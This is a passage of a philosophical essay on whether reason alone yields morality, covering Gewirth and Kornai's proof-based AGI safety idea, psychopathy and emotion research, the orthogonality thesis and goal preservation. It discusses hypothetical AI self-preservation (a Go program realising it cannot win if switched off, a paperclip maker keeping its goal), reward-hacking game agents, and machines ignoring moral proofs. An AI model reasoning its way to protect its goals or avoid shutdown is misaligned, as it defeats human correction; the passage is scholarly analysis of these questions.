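Against the third objection, Beyleveld lists four views that Albert could take of interference: it is required, others have a right to it, it is forbidden, or it is neither permitted nor forbidden. Beyleveld argues that since Albert must oppose interference, he can't hold a view that would allow him not to oppose it, which leaves only "forbidden". A goalkeeper is a counterexample, because she has to try to stop the penalty but doesn't think the striker is wrong to take it. Her aim already requires her to oppose the shot, so her view of what the striker may do doesn't have to require it as well.

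Korsgaard also thinks that Gewirth's argument fails, because it treats each agent's reasons as private. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, denies this and says that Korsgaard's appeal to Wittgenstein is unnecessary. Korsgaard's diagnosis looks right to me, but her remedy has problems too, as the last section explained.

Beyleveld also offers a more modest argument. Anyone who already believes that all agents deserve equal concern must give other people's need for freedom and well-being the same weight as their own, and so should accept Gewirth's principle. Beyleveld applies this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. This argument is much harder to resist, but it can't persuade someone who rejects impartiality, such as Caligula, which is why Gewirth avoided arguments of this kind.

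### Could the proof restrain a machine?

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's argument to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. He considered artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as people. The argument would apply to them because they would have purposes and be able to reason. He wrote that if the argument could be shown to be free of error, it would trump Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for any agent able to follow it.

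Kornai compares this to mathematical limits. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever its goals, and he hoped to bind machines to ethical principles in the same way.

Kornai's proposal requires someone to first show formally that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. Because the survival of humanity might depend on the proof, he wanted no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations. Human checking falls far short of that. From a few famous mistakes that went unnoticed for years, he estimated that at least one in a million papers in mathematics and physics contains faulty reasoning. Gewirth's argument is 380 pages long, and Beyleveld's skeleton version is 60.

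Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, say that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have carried out the formalisation Kornai called for, though they add that much remains to be done. But a conclusive argument needs true premises as well as valid steps. The computer check makes an error in the steps very unlikely, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the premises, so Kornai's condition has not been met.

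Even a conclusive proof would protect only those the machine recognised as agents. Kornai points out that people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and a machine might regard us much as we regard goldfish. Beyleveld answers that an agent should treat anything that behaves like an agent as one, because doing so by mistake violates nobody's rights, whereas failing to treat a real agent as one would violate the principle. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the agent already wants to obey the principle.

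An agent can also accept a proof without acting on it. Nobody can square the circle, but people, including those who believe in rights, violate one another's rights every day. Gewirth's argument, if sound, shows that they contradict themselves. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild and that people live with it all the time. His example is someone who eats cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't". He also cites the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can ignore any argument.

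Kornai therefore distinguishes acknowledging that a position is right from letting it guide one's future actions. The proof assistant Isabelle can check Gewirth's proof in under a second, but nobody thinks this makes it more likely to respect people's rights. A planner does act, but it may be no more inclined to respect rights. It follows the "ought" at the start of the argument, that it ought to protect its own freedom, because doing so helps it get what it wants. The "ought" at the end, that it ought to respect others' rights, may require it to give up what it wants, and its reason for following the first gives it no motive to follow the second.

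Kornai's tentative solution is competition between agents. He hopes someone will prove that any system of logic more powerful than the one used for Gewirth's argument also proves its conclusion. Agents that respect rights would then have an advantage over those that don't, and could restrain them. He calls these remarks speculative, and the same problem seems to remain, because a ruthless agent could adopt the more powerful logic, prove that it ought to respect rights, and ignore the result.

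In their later paper, Kornai and colleagues call a version of this "Hume's problem". They imagine a machine with one part that proves theorems and another that acts on its drives. Hume would expect the drives to determine what the machine does. Kornai and colleagues think that ethical behaviour may require the theorem-proving part to override them. They propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the machine can only prove theorems. If one of those designs obeys Gewirth's principle, it will be because its builders gave the theorem-proving part control over the drives.

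## What do people with reduced emotion show about moral judgement?

Psychologists and neurologists have studied people with unusually weak emotions, though no one has found an agent that reasons perfectly and feels nothing. If Hume was right that moral judgement depends on feeling, these people should have trouble telling right from wrong, however well they reason.

Researchers have used this evidence to argue for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that emotion influences moral judgement, for example when a bad mood makes us harsher. A stronger claim is that children need emotion to develop moral judgement. The strongest is that emotion is part of moral judgement itself, so someone with no feelings about cruelty can say "cruelty is wrong" without really judging that it is.

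Rationalists can accept that emotion influences moral judgement, just as tiredness affects people's arithmetic without being part of arithmetic. They can also accept that emotion plays a role in how moral judgement develops, since many children learn to add on their fingers and later add without them. But if emotion is part of moral judgement itself, the deducer can't judge anything to be wrong, whatever it learns about people.

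### Hypnosis, dirty desks and bitter drinks

One way to test whether feelings drive moral judgement is to make people feel an emotion and see whether their judgements change. Anger is a poor choice because it usually comes with relevant beliefs. If you are angry that someone stole your wallet, you also believe they had no right to take it. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, a defence of rationalism, May (2018) explains that sentimentalists therefore turned to disgust unrelated to the action being judged.

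The psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel disgusted whenever they read a certain word, then asked them to judge actions in short stories. The average rating for a story about bribery was about 79 without the disgust and 91 with it, on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). Other researchers had people sit at a filthy desk, smell something foul or drink something bitter, and also reported harsher judgements.

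May points out that these effects were inconsistent. Wheatley and Haidt tested only people who were easy to hypnotise, and another team found the effect mainly in people unusually aware of their bodily sensations. Most of the stories produced no effect. Even where disgust made a difference, it rarely turned approval into condemnation. In the bribery case, both groups thought the bribe was wrong.

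In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoff Goodwin combined 51 published and unpublished experiments on how disgust affects moral judgement, with more than 5,000 participants. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, so disgust would add about two points if ratings typically varied by 20. The unpublished experiments showed no effect, which suggests that researchers tended to publish experiments that found one. Landy and Goodwin concluded that the effect is extremely small at best and may not exist.

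These experiments give little support to the claim that emotion influences moral judgement. They are weaker evidence against the claim that emotion is part of moral judgement. A sentimentalist thinks we condemn bribery because of how we feel about bribery, and disgust at a dirty desk is a different feeling.

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols used disgust to test his theory that a rule becomes moral, and not just conventional, when people have strong feelings against breaking it. In 2002, he asked people about disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as snorting and spitting into a napkin at dinner. They rated these as more serious than ordinary bad manners and their wrongness as less dependent on anyone's permission, so they treated the disgusting breaches as somewhat more like moral wrongs. In a second experiment, people who were easily disgusted rated the disgusting breaches as more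 serious than other people did, but no less permissible.

If feeling turns conventions into moral rules, it is part of moral judgement. But Nichols did not vary how disgusted anyone was, and people who find spitting disgusting may also think that it upsets the other guests. Edward Royzman and his colleagues found some support for that explanation. In a much larger sample, they also failed to reproduce the difference between more and less squeamish people, so this evidence for Nichols's theory is weak.

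### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths are typically callous, manipulative and impulsive, and they feel little guilt or remorse. Nichols and the philosopher Jesse Prinz cite them as people who fail to grasp morality because they lack the right feelings. Researchers usually identify psychopaths using the Psychopathy Checklist, which covers personality traits and past offences.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes the test, which was first used with children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is not fine even then. Blair's participants, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having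 Psychopathic Disorder. His small group of psychopaths did not reliably draw the distinction, and tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, even with permission.

Blair had predicted that psychopaths would fail the test because he thought they may lack a mechanism by which signs of distress normally inhibit human aggression, much as a gesture of submission stops an attack in some other animals. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes how lacking this mechanism would affect learning, since a child who hits someone normally finds the victim's distress unpleasant and so learns that hitting is bad. Blair's result therefore bears mainly on the claim that people need emotion to develop moral judgement.

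The patients mistakenly said that breaking a convention was wrong even with permission. This was surprising, because we might expect someone who sees hitting as a mere breach of convention to say that it is fine with permission. The patients may have wanted to convince the researchers that they knew right from wrong.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that the community regards only half of the listed acts as moral violations, so calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although IQ and some components of psychopathy, including emotional deficits, did help explain performance. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence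 to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

This weakens the claim about development, because people with long-standing deficits in guilt and empathy could still pick out the moral wrongs, though perhaps with more difficulty. It is weaker evidence on whether emotion is part of moral judgement, because the prisoners were trying to match the community's verdicts, which even an agent that only deduces could learn to do. Researchers can address this problem by asking some participants what they find acceptable themselves and others what society would accept. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, results from American online workers suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others on both questions.

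It is also unclear how much anyone's grasp of morality depends on passing Blair's test. The philosopher Heidi Maibom observes that many so-called conventions seem moral. If a group agrees that only the person holding the talking stick may speak, interrupting is rude, and many people would call it wrong, even though the group could drop the rule at any time.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, that used two other kinds of test. In some, participants decided whether to harm one person to save several. In others, they judged which reasons matter most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the answers. In unpublished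 studies, the correlation was 0.03.

Even this small figure is hard to interpret. Most samples were students or members of the public who scored higher or lower on a questionnaire, not psychopathic offenders. The analysis also treated willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer, though utilitarians would often call it the right one. In a separate analysis of stated moral concerns, Marshall and colleagues found that people higher in psychopathy tended to give less weight to harm, with a stronger correlation of −0.26.

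Averages may also hide differences between kinds of psychopath and kinds of case. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four components of the Psychopathy Checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which may explain why studies using the total score disagree. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders about accidental harm. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits were more strongly linked to judgements about frightening people than to judgements about physically hurting them. These findings are correlations, but they fit the claim that emotion influences moral judgement, especially when the judgement depends on how a victim feels.

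People with serious emotional deficits mostly make the same moral judgements as others, which seems to count against the view that emotion is part of moral judgement. Prinz can reply that their judgements are second-hand, like a blind person's judgement that ripe bananas are yellow. That may be right, but he needs a way to recognise second-hand judgements other than by the absence of feeling. Otherwise, no correct answer from a psychopath could count against his theory.

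May's *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* (2023) mentions, as one possible sign, that some psychopaths misuse terms like "guilt" and "feeling bad" when they talk about their crimes. But people who had never felt guilty might well misuse the word "guilt" even if they understood "wrong" perfectly.

Maibom argues that psychopaths reason badly as well as feeling little. May gives the example of a burglar who found the elderly owner at home, shouting at him. The burglar beat the man unconscious, then napped on the sofa until the police woke him. Psychopaths also tend to have short attention spans and inflated ideas of their own importance. They learn poorly from punishment and have trouble recognising fear and sadness in people's faces. May thinks these problems can explain whatever is abnormal in their moral judgement, without reference to their lack of feeling.

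Sentimentalists can answer that psychopaths' bad reasoning may come from a lack of feeling, since someone who doesn't fear punishment has less reason to learn from it. And many people are impulsive and vain without being callous. Psychopathy impairs both reasoning and feeling, so neither side can use it to test the effect of losing just one.

Psychopaths differ from other people more clearly in how they act than in how they judge right and wrong. Maaike Cima and her colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as healthy people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm someone for the greater good, but no more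 likely to say it was acceptable.

If these findings are right, emotion matters more for acting on moral judgements than for making them. That would count against motivational internalism, because psychopaths would be amoralists, people who sincerely make moral judgements but aren't motivated by them. Michael Smith's weaker version, which makes an exception for irrational people, could still be true if Maibom is right that psychopaths reason badly.

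### Losing emotion as an adult

Psychopathy begins early in life, so it can't show what happens when someone learns morality with normal emotions and then loses them. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the inner underside of the front of the brain, comes closer to showing this. People with such damage tend to feel far less compassion, shame and guilt than others, but they keep their general intelligence, logical reasoning and knowledge of moral norms.

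Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six of these patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. The patients answered normally when the scenario had nothing to do with morality or when the harm was impersonal, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. Like everyone else, they rejected acts such as abandoning their own baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

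The patients differed from the others on 13 scenarios that set a greater good against direct harm to someone, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. The odds of a patient saying yes were about five times those in either comparison group. Six patients are too few to measure the difference precisely, but it appeared in all 13 scenarios. People with frontotemporal dementia, which often blunts emotions, also give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas involving personal harm.

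Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgements about dilemmas of this kind. Their result is fairly good evidence that emotion influences moral judgement. But May thinks it counts against the view that emotion is part of moral judgement, because the patients still made moral judgements, mostly normal ones, with much less emotion. A utilitarian might add that their abnormal judgements were correct. Sentimentalists can reply that the patients still had some feelings.

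The question is also a problem, because Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you...?" rather than "Is it acceptable to...?". Tassy and colleagues found that people can answer these differently, so the damage may have changed what the patients were willing to do without changing what they thought was right.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, had earlier described patients who made bad decisions even though they could reason well. One patient, whom he calls Elliot, had frontal lobe damage from the removal of a tumour. Elliot remained intelligent in many ways, but he could no longer stay on task or manage his time. He lost his job, and behaviour that some people called foolish and irrational also ended his marriages. Patients like him tend to give ordinary answers about how someone ought to choose in a hypothetical case, but they struggle to make their own choices,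 even when choosing apples at a shop.

Damasio explains this with somatic markers, his term for bodily feelings that make some options seem right and others wrong. Without them, a patient may know the pros and cons of each option and still fail to choose a sensible one. This suggests that feeling influences how people turn their judgements into decisions. It doesn't show that feeling is part of moral judgement specifically, because the patients have the same trouble choosing groceries.

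May argues that rationalists should expect emotion to help with reasoning on every subject, because people have limited time and attention. A planner that could compare all its options thoroughly would not need a gut feeling to narrow them down.

Prefrontal damage seems to do more harm in infancy than in adulthood. In 1999, a team that included Damasio described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and, unlike patients whose damage came in adulthood, also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. This supports the claim that people need emotion to develop moral judgement, but it is far from conclusive. There were only two cases, and the damaged region also helps people to weigh considerations and learn from experience.

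May accepts that emotion is important in development. Young children can't attend to everything around them and can't yet reason in complicated ways. An automatic reaction to another child's tears directs their attention to something that matters. He thinks adults who have learned what to look for do not need the feeling to make a moral judgement.

### Autism and conscience

In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral agency does not depend on empathy. Many autistic people are very conscientious, even though they often find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling. If morality depended on empathy, as Kennett takes Hume's account to imply, we would expect them to be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths are. Kennett drew on autistic people's own descriptions of working out, through observation and explicit reasoning, how to treat others considerately.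 She concluded that, unlike psychopaths, they care about finding out what reasons there are and acting on them. This is closer to Kant's picture of a moral person than to Hume's.

Many critics think that Kennett's argument confuses two meanings of "empathy". Someone may find it hard to recognise that a friend is upset, but care a great deal once they know. Autism often involves difficulty recognising feelings, but it does not imply a lack of concern. Nichols compares autistic people with psychopaths to defend sentimentalism. Blair found that autistic children could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and Nichols can explain this by saying that they care when other people suffer.

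The philosopher Victoria McGeer raised a different objection. Some autistic people describe a strong need for order and for rules that everyone follows, and McGeer argued that this need is itself a passion. If so, their conscientiousness has an emotional source, though not the one Hume emphasised. Kennett could answer that a feeling may result from recognising a reason, as Kant said of respect for the moral law. But it would be hard to tell from someone's description of their own motives which came first.

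Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, so a few written accounts by articulate adults can't settle what autism involves. May notes that severe autism might impair moral judgement by limiting a person's understanding of other people's projects and attachments. Someone could lack that understanding without feeling any less for others.

Kennett's argument makes it less plausible that every moral judgement involves spontaneous empathy. But every moral judgement might still involve some other emotion, such as guilt or indignation, and the argument can't show what an agent with no concern for anyone would do.

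### Desires and upbringing

None of the people in these studies is a purely logical agent, because they all have desires, which Hume would call passions. The burglar wanted the old man to be quiet, and an autistic person who works out how to be considerate wants to treat people well.

Even patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have some strong emotions. Koenigs and colleagues mention an experiment in which such patients were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, apparently out of anger. Rejecting an offer meant getting nothing, so a planner that cared only about money would have accepted.

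Most of these people also grew up among people who feel. The patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood had normal emotions when they learned right from wrong. A psychopath may never have felt much guilt, but he has heard others condemn cruelty since childhood. Neither case shows whether agents that had never felt anything, and had never met anyone who did, would come up with the idea that some actions are wrong.

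May says rationalists would expect an android to acquire moral judgement without emotions if it lived among other social creatures and could learn their rules, predict the consequences of actions and understand other minds. But he thinks an android that could only reason, and had no goals, desires or behaviour, would probably be incapable of full moral judgement. The deducer has no desires, so it would probably fall short even on May's account, which doesn't require sentiments.

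## Would a more intelligent agent reason its way to moral goals?

Unlike a deducer, a planner has goals, and it might think them over and come to want something better. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers whether greater intelligence would make this more likely, and treats the question as a dispute between Hume and Kant. He imagines a series of machines, each designing a more intelligent successor, and asks what would happen to their values.

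A machine could have any goals, however intelligent and rational it was, if Hume was right. If Kant was right, some values are more rational than others, so a later machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if intelligence brings that kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion".

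Chalmers has doubts about whether a more intelligent agent would reason its way to moral goals. A machine might be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, and Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality. Even if intelligence affects values, it might not push them towards morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain.

### The orthogonality thesis

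Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This sounds like Hume's view that beliefs can't move an agent without a desire. If Hume is right, an agent won't acquire new motives just by learning more. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right about this.

Even if some beliefs, such as "it is wrong to let a stranger drown", motivate whoever holds them, an intelligent agent might still not act morally. It might hold this belief but also have a desire to count grains of sand that always outweighs it. It might be brilliant at planning and never form the belief. Or it might have nothing resembling a belief or a desire, yet still be very good at achieving whatever goal its builders chose.

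Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An excellent planner might lack some faculty needed to understand them. So a Kantian can accept the orthogonality thesis and add that the sand counter, however clever, is missing part of reason. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it leaves open whether immoral goals are irrational.

Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is won't get much done. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that avoids these problems.

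He points out how much someone has to believe to deny even this. Suppose a powerful being threatens to destroy humanity unless we design a machine that is good at counting sand, and gives us a million years and enormous resources to do it. Anyone who thinks no intelligent agent could have the goal of counting sand has to say that we would fail.

This is a strong argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend only the possibility of immoral machines and then treat hostile ones as likely.

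### Why keep an immoral goal?

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent would usually protect its final goal, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer wants. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) gives the example of wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, and your team would be more likely to lose.

The argument applies only to final goals. An agent will drop a plan or a subgoal when it finds a better way to achieve its final goals.

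Suppose a planner wants only that there be as many paperclips as possible, and its factory is poisoning a town's water. It studies moral philosophy and comes to know that its goal is immoral and that it ought to care about the townspeople instead. It is able to rewrite its own goals, and it makes these estimates:

| Choice | Paperclips it expects |
|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 10 billion |
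| Adopt the goal of protecting the town | 1 billion |

The planner needs a standard for choosing between the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares them by the number of paperclips and keeps the goal it has. It still understands what it learned, and it might be better than any philosopher at explaining why poisoning towns is wrong, but this knowledge doesn't change either number in the table.

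Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a case where the numbers come out the other way. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. It obeys, because obeying leads to more paperclips. (Häggström notes that this might not work on an agent that followed a newer and disputed decision theory, designed partly to resist blackmail.)

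Bostrom lists some less dramatic exceptions. For example, an agent might delete part of its goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. But none of these changes happens because the new goal is morally better, and the captor could have succeeded just as well by demanding a worse one.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He concedes that this answer is a bit circular, since it assumes that a final goal can survive any amount of reflection, which is part of what his critics doubt.

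People's goals do change, and Bostrom suggests that this is often because we don't know exactly what our goals are. Someone who wants to live well may discover that she was wrong about what living well involves. An agent with a similarly open goal could reason its way towards morality, and goal preservation wouldn't stop it, because the discovery would help it achieve its original goal. The paperclip maker couldn't do this, because its goal isn't open in that way.

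### Stepping back from the board

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think it is implausible that a superintelligent agent would pursue a narrow goal without questioning it. Bostrom's thesis is only about skill at planning, but people who worry about superintelligence imagine something that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual domain, and humans can reflect on their goals. Even a person brought up to care only about counting sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, and a superintelligence should be better at this kind of reflection than we are.

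Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who fear such machines suppose that the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have these thoughts but never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare the machine to an adult who, when playing chess against a young child, may step back from the game and let the child win so that they both enjoy it.

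But the adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before sitting down to play. And the line doesn't look arbitrary given the machine's goal of winning, since being switched off affects whether it wins and the value of promises mostly doesn't.

Häggström adds that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe the claim. So Müller and Cannon's argument requires that some things are more important than winning. If "important" means important to the machine, this is false, because the machine cares only about winning. If it means something like "required by the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree and go on playing. They need a sense of "important" that doesn't depend on what the machine wants but would still matter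 to it.

Dung replies that being able to revise a goal does not give an agent a motive to revise it. Most people could set fire to their own homes but have no reason to. He accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions, but denies that it would have to care about them.

Müller and Cannon can answer that humans do revise their goals and act on the new ones. One of Dung's two responses is that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat for the sake of a cause, and parents generally don't love their children as a means to getting food.

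His other response, that machines may get their goals in a different way, is better. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system to collect more of it. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. In such systems, skill and goal seem to be independent. Dung leaves open whether this would also be true of the very broad abilities of a superintelligence, or of systems that learn in other ways.

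The American philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and morality may be harder to separate. As Dung reports, Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, so an agent couldn't easily lose one without damaging the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. His view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since he claims only that intelligent agents would normally turn out moral. But psychopaths seem to differ from other people more in what they do than in what they judge to be wrong, which fits Dung's view at least as well as Railton's.

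Anecdotal evidence about very intelligent people is mixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists who behaved badly, among them the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis. We can't infer much from either observation about an agent that has never cared for anyone, because the scientists all grew up among other people. Many of those who left Germany were also Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to leave.

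*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Aaronson's deeper worry that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't see education as a way to improve people morally. But education can improve people by showing them how to act on concerns they already have. For example, someone who wants her children to be healthy will take better care of them once she knows about germs.

### Pain on a Tuesday

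If no goal were irrational in itself, reflection could never show an agent that its goal was a mistake. Parfit gave one of the best-known arguments that some goals are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that the pain will hurt as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as anyone would, so he can't point to any difference between the days that would justify his preference. If his preference is irrational, then Hume was wrong to think that a preference can go against reason only by resting on a false belief or a bad choice of means.

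Sharon Street, who accepted that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torment people, has defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her readings of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged on Monday. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict.

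On that reading, someone who thinks all rationality is instrumental can also find fault with him, since he keeps making plans that he will try to undo. The conflict disappears if he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he has it. But then it's doubtful whether he is in agony at all, and his preference looks less mad. This makes the example less clear-cut, though most people will still feel that something is wrong with his Monday planning.

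If Parfit is right about him, the fault seems to be that he treats like cases differently for no reason. An agent that saved drowning strangers unless they wore green coats would have the same fault. A selfish agent might have it too, if the difference between oneself and others is no better a reason than the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. But an agent that cares about nobody's pain on any day, like the paperclip maker, isn't making an arbitrary distinction, so its critics need a further principle of reason that it violates.

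It's also unclear whether the man would change if he agreed with Parfit. On Monday, somebody offers him a pill that would make him care about Tuesdays like any other day. He is due to be in agony on Tuesday and could swap that for a slight ache on Wednesday. If he takes the pill, he will make the swap. But by his present preferences the agony counts for nothing and the ache counts for a little, so the pill makes things worse. He can believe that his preference is irrational and still keep it, unless he also wants to be rational for its own sake.

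### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström says that to show a superintelligence would be moral, they would also need to show that it could discover these truths and that knowing them would make it act on them. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical that all three are true, but admits that if they were, his case for goal preservation would mostly fail.

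The last part of the package is a strong form of motivational internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41% did so for internalism and 45% for externalism. Philosophers probably don't combine realism with internalism very often, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

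Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't help. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could reply, as they do about the amoralist, that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but Dung finds this reply "not comforting."

A realist could object that a machine that can't make genuine moral judgements isn't superior to us in every domain, so it isn't really a superintelligence. That may be correct about the word "superintelligence", but the machine could still be better than we are at engineering, persuasion and strategy, and it wouldn't need moral understanding to run its factories. Häggström's version of internalism is stronger than the one Dung attacks, because it holds that moral knowledge would compel a sufficiently intelligent agent to act. Dung's reply doesn't refute this stronger version. But the stronger version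 is a claim about how such agents would behave, so the definition of "moral judgement" can't establish it.

A moral superintelligence might not be good for us, either. Häggström discusses a scenario of Bostrom's in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. The superintelligence then has a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* raises a similar possibility. Every rational agent wants knowledge, and in seeking it superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose that changes what they all want. Humans might not matter to that purpose.

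### Arguments and minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues against searching for a moral principle that every artificial intelligence must come to accept. His reason is that minds are physical systems, and any system that accepts an argument could be altered to reject it. He thinks people find this hard to believe because they imagine a "ghost in the machine", a reasonable core that would accept a good argument whatever the machinery around it did. If he is right, Kornai's hope of restraining machines with a proof could succeed only for machines whose design makes them act on proofs.

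Yudkowsky's claim doesn't refute moral realism, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that he meant it to cover mathematics and science too. Someone could build a machine that accepts every premise of the proof that there is no largest prime number but, like Carroll's tortoise, never accepts the conclusion, and the conclusion would still be true.

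Mathematics does differ from morality in that getting it wrong makes an agent less capable. A machine that can't do arithmetic, or that concludes it should drink poison because the poison would kill it, won't achieve much. We can therefore expect capable agents to agree about a good deal of mathematics and science, even though minds that reason differently are possible. However, a machine built to make paperclips can reject every moral argument it hears and still make paperclips very well.

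Anyone who expects intelligence to lead to moral goals has to reject or at least weaken this last point. They need a standard for judging goals that doesn't come from the goals an agent already has. They also need to show that an agent can't become very good at planning without applying that standard to itself and being motivated by the result. Parfit's example gives some support to the idea that such a standard exists, but it doesn't support the claim about planning.

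Their opponents have to defend the idea that a final goal can stay fixed while the agent comes to understand everything else, including the case against that goal. Armstrong gives strong reasons to think that some possible agents are like this. It is much less certain that the agents people actually build will have one precise goal. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a middle position in which reflection leads agents to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they start. An agent that began with some concern for other people, among many other wants, might then reason its way to a more consistent morality, while one that began with the goal of making paperclips might keep that goal.

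## Could it be rational to stop calculating what pays in each case?

A planner usually has good reason to keep its goals as they are. But if nobody will deal with a planner that breaks its promises whenever that serves its goals, the planner may conclude from its own calculations that it should stop calculating each time.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A cheesemaker and a winemaker live far apart and will deal with each other only once. Each promises to send the other a crate of goods, and each can then send the crate or keep it. This is what the outcomes are worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

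| | Winemaker sends | Winemaker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheesemaker sends | Both get 2/3 | Cheesemaker gets 0, winemaker gets 1 |
| Cheesemaker keeps | Cheesemaker gets 1, winemaker gets 0 | Both get 1/3 |

If the winemaker sends the wine, the cheesemaker gets 1 by keeping her cheese and only 2/3 by sending it. If he keeps the wine, she gets 1/3 by keeping the cheese and nothing by sending it. Keeping the cheese is better for her either way, and he is in the same position with his wine. So if each makes the choice that is better for them, they both get 1/3, although they could both have had 2/3 by sending their goods.

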